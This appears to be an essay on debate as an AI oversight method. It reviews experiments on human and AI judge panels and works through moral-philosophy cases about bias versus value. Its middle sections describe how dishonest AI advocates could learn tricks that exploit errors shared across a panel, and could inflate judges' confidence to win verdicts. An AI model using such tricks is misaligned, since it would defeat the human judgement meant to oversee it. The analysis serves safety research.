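| Unlimited | 0 | 0.072 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between judges, seven judges reduce the variance only as much as two and a half independent ones would, and an unlimited number only as much as about three and a third. Low variance doesn't guarantee a good verdict, because if each judge is wrong 60% of the time, a panel with little variation will reliably be wrong.

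Adding judges to a panel cannot remove errors that all of them share. Suppose every judge gets the same 20% of questions wrong and has a 75% chance of being right on each of the others, for an average accuracy of 60%. A seven-judge majority is then right on 74% of all questions, slightly more than if the errors had been independent, but no larger panel can exceed 80%. If the advocates learn which questions the judges all get wrong and steer half of all debates to them, the seven-judge majority is right only 46% of the time.

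Laddha and colleagues found that the errors of real AI judges overlap heavily. They asked 16 small language models to decide whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct, then formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the best five. If the judges' errors had been independent, a panel would have been right about 97% of the time. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The judges had reference answers to compare with, so their errors overlapped even on a task easier than judging a debate.

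A panel of judges who fail on different questions should do better than one whose judges fail on the same questions. But Laddha and colleagues note that choosing the ideal panel would require knowing which judge errs on which case, which nobody knows when the panel is needed. Developers can estimate how much the judges' errors overlap by using questions with known answers, but they have to hope the overlap is the same on other questions.

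### A test with human judges

Belief bias, Irving and colleagues' main worry about human judges, is an error that judges may well share. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), María Victoria Carro and colleagues measured how debate and voting affect this bias, using 507 human judges in five experiments.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. Each judge first picked one of two general statements about a topic, for example that people have, or have not, built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs, and a program randomly removed judges from a group that was too large. This balance let them observe debate both correcting mistaken judges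 and misleading correct ones.

The judges then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the judge believed. The judges then chose again.

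| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 judges in the main debate experiment | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The 47 with a true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| The 45 with a false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| 80 judges who questioned a single AI adviser instead | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Nineteen of the 92 judges moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. About 35% of those who started out wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who started out right, so the difference isn't explained by more judges having started out wrong. Debate seems to have helped them respond to the truth. But coin tosses could fairly easily produce the final result of 53 correct answers out of 92, so the experiment is better evidence that the judges improved than that they were reliable.

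Belief bias was weaker after the debate but still large. The gap between the two groups of judges narrowed from 42 points to 26, and most judges who began with a false general belief still chose the wrong answer. These judges had no personal stake in supersonic aircraft, so the daughter's feelings about her father's death are likely to be harder to shift.

The single adviser raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. The debate raised their confidence from 58 to 68 and also made them more accurate.

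Debate may also have taught judges something about the wider topic. Another 89 people watched a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as the judges who answered the debated question, but their accuracy was not reliably better than chance.

#### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three after the judges had given their verdicts. The three judges in each group had seen the same debate. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the best result with human judges.

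Most of that gain came from the debate. Individual judges in a pool that largely overlapped with these groups were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so combining their votes seems to have added between one and four points. The starting figures also exaggerate the benefit of voting, because when judges are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is right less often than a single judge. The advantage of weighting over a simple majority was only two groups out of 72.

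The groups' starting beliefs mattered more than the method of voting, which could not distinguish a correct majority from a mistaken one. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86% of groups where most members had begun with a true general belief, but in only 44% of groups where most had begun with a false one.

Confidence was still a useful signal. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74%. With a cut-off of 85 it was 75%, but this left only 28% of the judgements. Accepting only confident verdicts would therefore reduce mistakes by leaving most questions undecided.

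Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Small groups of judges talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion. In another experiment, one person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. By contrast, Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Navajas and others in which one-minute discussions in small groups improved collective estimates.

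### Panels of AI judges

AI judges benefited less. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could have been chance. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so the advocates had less to teach them.

The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after debate when it was given the true belief, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was given the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Being told to believe something is different from believing it, and these judges were also told to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have given more weight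 to the instruction to hold it.

Larger panels of such judges were not clearly more accurate. After debate, simple majority votes among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8% of the time, and votes among seven copies were right 56.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The copies had the same weaknesses, and the researchers had given most members of each panel the same belief, so voting mainly reproduced that belief.

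#### Minority judges who gave up the right answer

When AI judges discussed the case, they tended to join the majority. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, 25% of the judges in the minority switched sides, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Requiring a unanimous decision raised the minority's switching rate to 54%. It also lowered the accuracy of panels that had begun with a correct majority from 92.6% to 81.9%.

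The pressure to conform could in principle have helped as often as it hurt. But minority judges with a true general belief gave up correct answers more often than minority judges with a false one adopted them:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
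| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of copies, the judges who held the true belief had also been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer the simpler explanation that models told to believe something false may have committed to it more firmly. The difference between the two kinds of minority judge was not statistically clear once the researchers allowed for confidence. The judges were also persuading each other, without trained advocates to expose their mistakes.

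Discussion raised the accuracy of varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of the same judge from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied judges came from different models and had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

Laddha and colleagues found that discussion hurt even when the judges were different models. Three judges gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their views for up to five rounds. The best mixed panel scored 3.3 points lower than its strongest member did alone. The researchers suspect that a simple verdict of right or wrong gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that had been correct.

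### When advocates learn to persuade the panel

The advocates in Carro and colleagues' experiments had not trained against their judges. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, addresses the more dangerous case in debates that break a claim into smaller and smaller ones. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest advocates win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the danger. It also argues that larger juries won't help if their members share a bias, and that a jury must be reliable on the worst claims an advocate can steer it towards, not just accurate on average.

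A small calculation shows how much protection different weaknesses might give. Suppose an advocate has 20 tricks, and each has a 30% chance of working on any particular judge, independently of the others. Against one judge, at least one trick is almost certain to work. To win over a panel, a single trick has to work on most of its members:

| Judges | Chance that a given trick wins a majority | Chance that at least one of 20 tricks does |
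|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 13% | 93% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 41% |

Seven judges give little protection against this advocate, but 21 give substantial protection. Stopping an advocate with more tricks would take a larger panel, and no panel of any size can stop a trick that works on everyone. Warnings from an equally skilled opponent might lower the 30% figure for some tricks.

Weighting votes by confidence may also become riskier as advocates improve. It helped in the experiment because confident judges were more often right, but an advocate whose reward depends on weighted votes will learn to make its supporters feel certain. The single AI adviser had already raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists confidence weighting, pooled judgements and discussion among judges as open questions about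 how to limit systematic human error.

Complete agreement among judges can be a warning sign. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, ancient Israel's high court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict him. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that the same logic applies to any group verdict where someone might have captured the judges. Suppose seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time on a hard question. In honest debates, they all agree only 3% of the time. If there is a 5% chance beforehand that one advocate has found a trick that persuades every judge, a unanimous verdict raises that chance to 64%. On an easy question, where each judge is right 95% of the time, unanimity is normal and the chance rises only to 7%.

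## Bias and value in moral questions

A judge who thinks 91 is prime is wrong, regardless of how anyone feels about it. It is harder to say whether the daughter's horror of letting anyone die is a bias. Calling it one assumes that it has no bearing on whether her father's pneumonia should be treated, and whether it does is part of what she is trying to decide. Correcting all of the first judge's errors would produce a perfect judge of primes, but the daughter needs some leanings to be able to choose at all.

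The difficulty comes from what debate is supposed to find out. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes human values as roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, corrected by reflection. The right answer might then be the one a person would give after learning about their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. On that definition, the daughter's dispositions are part of the answer. The essay also argues that the definition may not pick out anything definite, because people don't have an inner rational self whose choices are merely distorted by error.

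In its research agenda on human judges, AISI lists "moral blind spots" among their possible errors. It also assumes that an AI system's output has a quality that someone could in theory know. That assumption is safe for computer code. It may also hold for the daughter's question if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, but nobody has a list of them to check her verdict against. If the right answer is instead whatever she would value on reflection, the standard for correcting her biases comes from her own mind, which has those biases.

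A woman may be horrified at withholding antibiotics from her father because she believes he would suffocate in pain without them. If good nursing would prevent that, an advocate can prove it, and her horror may fade. The case is harder if she knows the facts and is still horrified.

### Whether she stands by it

One test is to tell the daughter what is moving her and ask whether she wants it to. The advocates can do this during the debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* counts pointing out a judge's biases as a legitimate argument, and suggests that a biased judge who is willing to adjust could still produce unbiased debates. If the daughter learns that she has sided with the last speaker nine times out of ten, she will surely disown the habit. But she may defend being moved by the thought of her father dying when she could have prevented it, on the grounds that any decent daughter would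 be.

But people endorse bad dispositions and disown good ones. A bigot may be proud of his bigotry, and a daughter brought up to see grief as self-indulgence may disown a horror that comes from love. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't want that. Most people would side with the wish, and Carlsmith asks why, since both are just desires.

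Her answer may also depend on when she gives it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may call its effect brainwashing, but would call the effect insight after reading it. An advocate that can change what the daughter values can probably also change what she endorses, so her approval after the debate proves little. But if she relied only on what she approved of beforehand, she couldn't learn anything.

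Disowning a disposition doesn't remove it, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of moral cases influenced even professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

### Whether the verdict survives a new presentation

Another test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as speaking order, length or wording, and see whether the verdict changes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example from hiring. Researchers answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving each a name that sounded White or African American. The name affected the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree the name shouldn't have mattered.

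The same reasoning can set a minimum for the daughter's error rate even when no one knows the right choice. Suppose she chooses antibiotics in 90% of debates about whether to "let him die" and in 40% of debates about whether to "respect his refusal", and half the debates use each wording. If antibiotics are the right choice, she is wrong in 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 35% overall. If they are the wrong choice, she is wrong 65% of the time, so at least 35% of her verdicts are wrong in either case.

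A verdict that stays the same however the case is worded can still come from prejudice, if the prejudice is strong enough. Deciding which differences in wording shouldn't affect the verdict is itself a moral judgement. For example, "letting him die" and "respecting his refusal" may be two descriptions of the same act, or the first may state a fact that the second leaves out.

Vivid language is just as hard to classify. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Imagining them vividly seems to improve his judgement. A vivid description of the father's breathing might also help the daughter understand her choice, or it might overwhelm her.

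Philosophers disagree about which details are morally irrelevant, even in cases they have studied for decades. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Peter Singer attributes the difference to an evolved reaction to killing at close quarters, which he thinks has no moral importance. Someone who believes it is wrong to use a man's body to stop the trolley will reply that the two cases differ morally, not just in how they are presented.

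### Whether it fits her other judgements

The philosopher John Rawls proposed checking moral judgements against one another until they reach a *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with her *considered judgements*, made when she was well informed, calm and had nothing to gain or lose. She looks for principles that explain them, then adjusts both principles and judgements until they agree. In the wide version of the method, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant knowledge from fields such as psychology.

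The daughter is upset and has a great deal to lose, so Rawls would not start from her first reaction. But she can compare it with judgements she made when she was calmer. Perhaps she supported her aunt's decision to stop dialysis, and would be outraged if doctors overrode a stranger's signed refusal. Her horror then seems inconsistent with her other judgements. Coherence doesn't determine which judgement she should revise, though, and she could decide that she was wrong about her aunt.

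Rawls accepted that one person might reach different equilibria, depending on where she started and how her reflection went. Critics add that a coherent set of beliefs may still be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that justification comes from having considered all the relevant arguments, not from the starting judgements alone.

Suppose the three tests gave these results for one particular daughter:

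| Her disposition | She endorses it | It survives changes of order, length and wording | It fits her other judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with whoever spoke last | No | No | No |
| Horror of letting anyone die | Yes | Yes | No |
| Respect for signed refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contempt for people with dementia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests reveal her habit of siding with the last speaker, but they give conflicting results for her horror. They also give the same results for her contempt for people with dementia as for her respect for signed refusals.

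### When the advocates argue about the tests

If the daughter will discount any disposition she comes to see as a bias, each advocate gains by convincing her that the dispositions opposing its case are biases. The advocate for honouring the document can say that her horror is only panic, and the advocate for antibiotics can say that she clings to the document because it spares her the guilt of choosing.

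The advocates can argue over each test. On endorsement, one can ask whether she wants panic to rule her, and the other whether she wants to be a daughter who feels nothing. They can also dispute which changes of wording are harmless. On coherence, one can remind her of her aunt, while the other cites a friend who refused treatment, received it anyway and was glad. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that a person who meets an appealing conception of justice may revise her judgements to match it, even if it doesn't fit them exactly. A superhuman advocate could compose such a conception for her on the spot.

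Irving and colleagues expected something like this, since they thought perfect advocates would probably try to influence a judge's belief bias, for better or worse. But there is also a risk that both advocates explain away whatever opposes them. Suppose the daughter's dispositions have a total weight of +2 in log-odds for the document and −3 for antibiotics, which gives the document a 27% chance. If each advocate persuades her to discount half of what opposes it, the weights fall to +1 and −1.5 and the chance rises to 38%. If each persuades her to discount 90%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.3 and the chance is 48%, so the verdict is close to a coin toss and her values and biases have almost no influence on it.

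The judge could protect herself by writing down, before the debate, what shouldn't affect her verdict. This should work for speaking order and length, because she has no stake in defending them. It doesn't work for her horror, because deciding in advance whether it should count would decide much of the case.

### Two judges with the same verdict

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name *Repugnant Conclusion* to the claim that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of happy people. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the claim and argues for it with three imaginary worlds. On this scale, a life at level 0 is neither worth living nor worth ending:

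| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, because it makes everyone in A slightly happier and adds people whose lives are worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare and complete equality. If both steps are right, Z is better than A, but most philosophers reject that conclusion.

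Suppose two superhuman advocates debate A against Z before two judges, Ruth and Tom, who both choose A. Ruth can't picture large numbers, so 100 million people feel much the same to her as one million. Tom understands the numbers but rejects on principle the idea that many small amounts of welfare can add up to outweigh a flourishing life. On a panel, their votes would count the same.

Huemer thinks that many people who reject Z are like Ruth. He argues that intuition handles large quantities badly, and gives the example of folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half 50 times. Most people guess that the result would be less than 100 feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles. He also suspects that people imagine living in each world and choose the one they would enjoy more. He points out that this method ignores how many people live in each world, so it can't settle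 whether the number matters.

We could ask Ruth whether she would trust her reaction if she knew it was almost the same for one million people as for 100 million. She may say no. But by then the advocate for A will probably have explained Tom's principle to her, and she may adopt it to defend a verdict she had already reached. It would be better to ask both judges for their reasons before the debate.

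Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, suggests a test that doesn't depend on how people explain their own judgments. He compares two years of torture with 4, 8, 16 and eventually 128 years of very mild hangnail pain. If being able to imagine enormous numbers would change someone's mind, their confidence that the torture is worse should start to fall while the numbers are still imaginable. Pummer finds that for many people, including himself, this confidence doesn't fall.

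To apply this to Ruth and Tom, someone could compare ten people at level 100, whose total welfare is 1,000, with groups at level 3. The answers here are invented:

| People at level 3 | Their total welfare | Ruth's confidence that the ten are better | Tom's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 95% | 95% |
| 200 | 600 | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 55% | 95% |

The last row shows the choice between A and Z with every number divided by 100,000. Ruth's confidence falls once she can picture the people, which suggests that her original verdict came from a limit of her imagination. Tom's confidence stays the same, as his principle predicts.

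The test can mislead. If Ruth is insensitive even to hundreds of people, her answers will look like Tom's. And Tom might waver because he notices the total growing, even though he thinks no total would be enough. Pummer also considers a sequence that seems to lead to the opposite conclusion, in which 10,000 hangnail pains seem worse than one second of torture, 20,000 worse than two seconds, and so on. He replies that many people stop agreeing once the torture becomes long enough. Still, each advocate could start with the sequence that favors its side and get the judge to commit herself early.

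More questions would show whether Tom really holds his principle. He should be able to say which step from A to Z he rejects, and why. He should also be able to respond to Alastair Norcross's argument, which Huemer cites, that if no amount of inconvenience can outweigh a death, governments should lower speed limits drastically, which few people want. If Tom has good answers, or changes his driving, his verdict reflects a considered value. If he has never thought about such cases, he may have adopted the principle because it let him keep a conclusion he liked.

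Even then, Ruth's insensitivity is only a failure by her own standards if she thinks numbers should matter. Philosophers disagree about whether to distrust reactions like hers. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, finds the case for distrusting them unconvincing. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, defends the view that no amount of mild discomfort is worse than extreme suffering. He answers the objection that this view neglects numbers by arguing that its critics neglect intensity. Human philosophers already argue over which disposition is the bias, so superhuman advocates could certainly do the same.

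### Different routes to different values

If the daughter had one settled set of values underneath her confusions, enough reflection might uncover it. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a set. He contrasts them with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design, where anyone can read what it values. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and judgements that reflection could sort out in several ways.

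The order in which someone reads books or has experiences may change what they conclude, even if they eventually read and experience everything. Suppose the daughter spends a week with contented dementia patients, then reads her father's old letters about his own mother's decline. The patients may convince her that her father as he is now matters most, and the letters may then seem like the fears of someone who didn't know better. If she reads the letters first, she may see the patients as her father would have. She would know the same facts either way, and might think she had reflected well. Carlsmith asks what counts as an evaluative bias "if there is no independent evaluative truth".

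This weakens the original comparison between a debate and a game of Go. Moves in Go don't change how anyone counts the score, but a moral argument can change how the judge weighs everything she hears afterwards.

Carlsmith considers distinguishing persuasion from mind-hacking by asking whether the message would have worked regardless of its content. Two AI advocates make this easy to check. If the same techniques win for either side, the content isn't what moves the daughter. But this test would also flag people's attachment to whichever town they grew up in, which few regard as brainwashing. It would also miss any messages that take over a mind because of their content, if such messages are possible.

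Different routes may lead a person to different values, but Carlsmith doesn't conclude that all values are equally good for that person. He thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would end up devoted to eating bricks or torturing cats. A commenter on the essay suggested improving one's judgement in small steps, trusting the judgement reached at each step to choose the next. The commenter thought this would help with the most obvious problems, but that every step would still involve a value judgement.

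### What a stable verdict is evidence of

A supporter of debate could reply that the daughter can test for all this by holding hundreds of debates and varying the order, the wording, the lines of argument and the models that argue. If the document wins nearly every time, that must be evidence of something. And if her values are whatever survives reflection, a verdict that survives so many challenges is a good candidate for what she values.

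A stable verdict is evidence that the judge has a strong leaning, but repetition can't show whether that leaning is a value or a prejudice, just as it couldn't distinguish reasons from bias. Suppose she begins with three explanations that she thinks equally likely: a settled value, a deep prejudice, or no strong leaning. Suppose also that a stable result has a 90% chance under each of the first two and a 10% chance under the third. After seeing a stable result, she should assign about 47% each to the value and the prejudice, and about 5% to having no strong leaning.

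Hundreds of debates may also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may produce more closely correlated work than people do. Advocates trained on the same judge could find the same weakness in that judge every time. Carlsmith raises a more extreme possibility, an idea so captivating that it takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. Every version would then reach the same conclusion, and he isn't sure that someone who defines value by reflection could call that conclusion wrong.

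She would therefore learn more by varying what precedes the debate than by repeating it unchanged. If the document still wins whether she visits the patients or reads the letters first, and whether she decides in the week of the diagnosis or months later, fewer passing influences can explain the verdict. Someone who thinks values depend on reflection might then say that the remaining disposition is her value, however ugly others find it, though someone who believes in independent moral facts could still say she is wrong.

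### Moving people from wrong moral sentiments

Irving and colleagues asked whether people can be convinced to abandon "initially wrong moral sentiments". They proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then comparing the bias after debates of one step (an answer with no reply), two steps and three steps.

The hiring example fits this design well. Judges would decide whether to interview an applicant, first from the résumé alone and then after the advocates had argued about it. Suppose they accept 50% of applicants with White-sounding names and 40% of otherwise identical applicants with African American-sounding names, and debate narrows this to 48% and 46%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to two, and nobody needed to know which applicants were best. (The researchers would also have to check that judges weren't just hiding their prejudice because they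 knew they were in an experiment.)

But the design works because most people already agree that an applicant's name shouldn't matter. Debate is much harder to test on a wrong that most judges still accept. In a slaveholding society, many judges would have endorsed their contempt for enslaved people and insisted that race was relevant, so they wouldn't have seen a racial gap in their verdicts as an error. An advocate might still have reached them by appealing to something they already believed, such as that it is cruel to take a child from its mother. The judges could then have made their views consistent by giving up slavery, or by deciding that the cruelty didn't count when the mother was enslaved.
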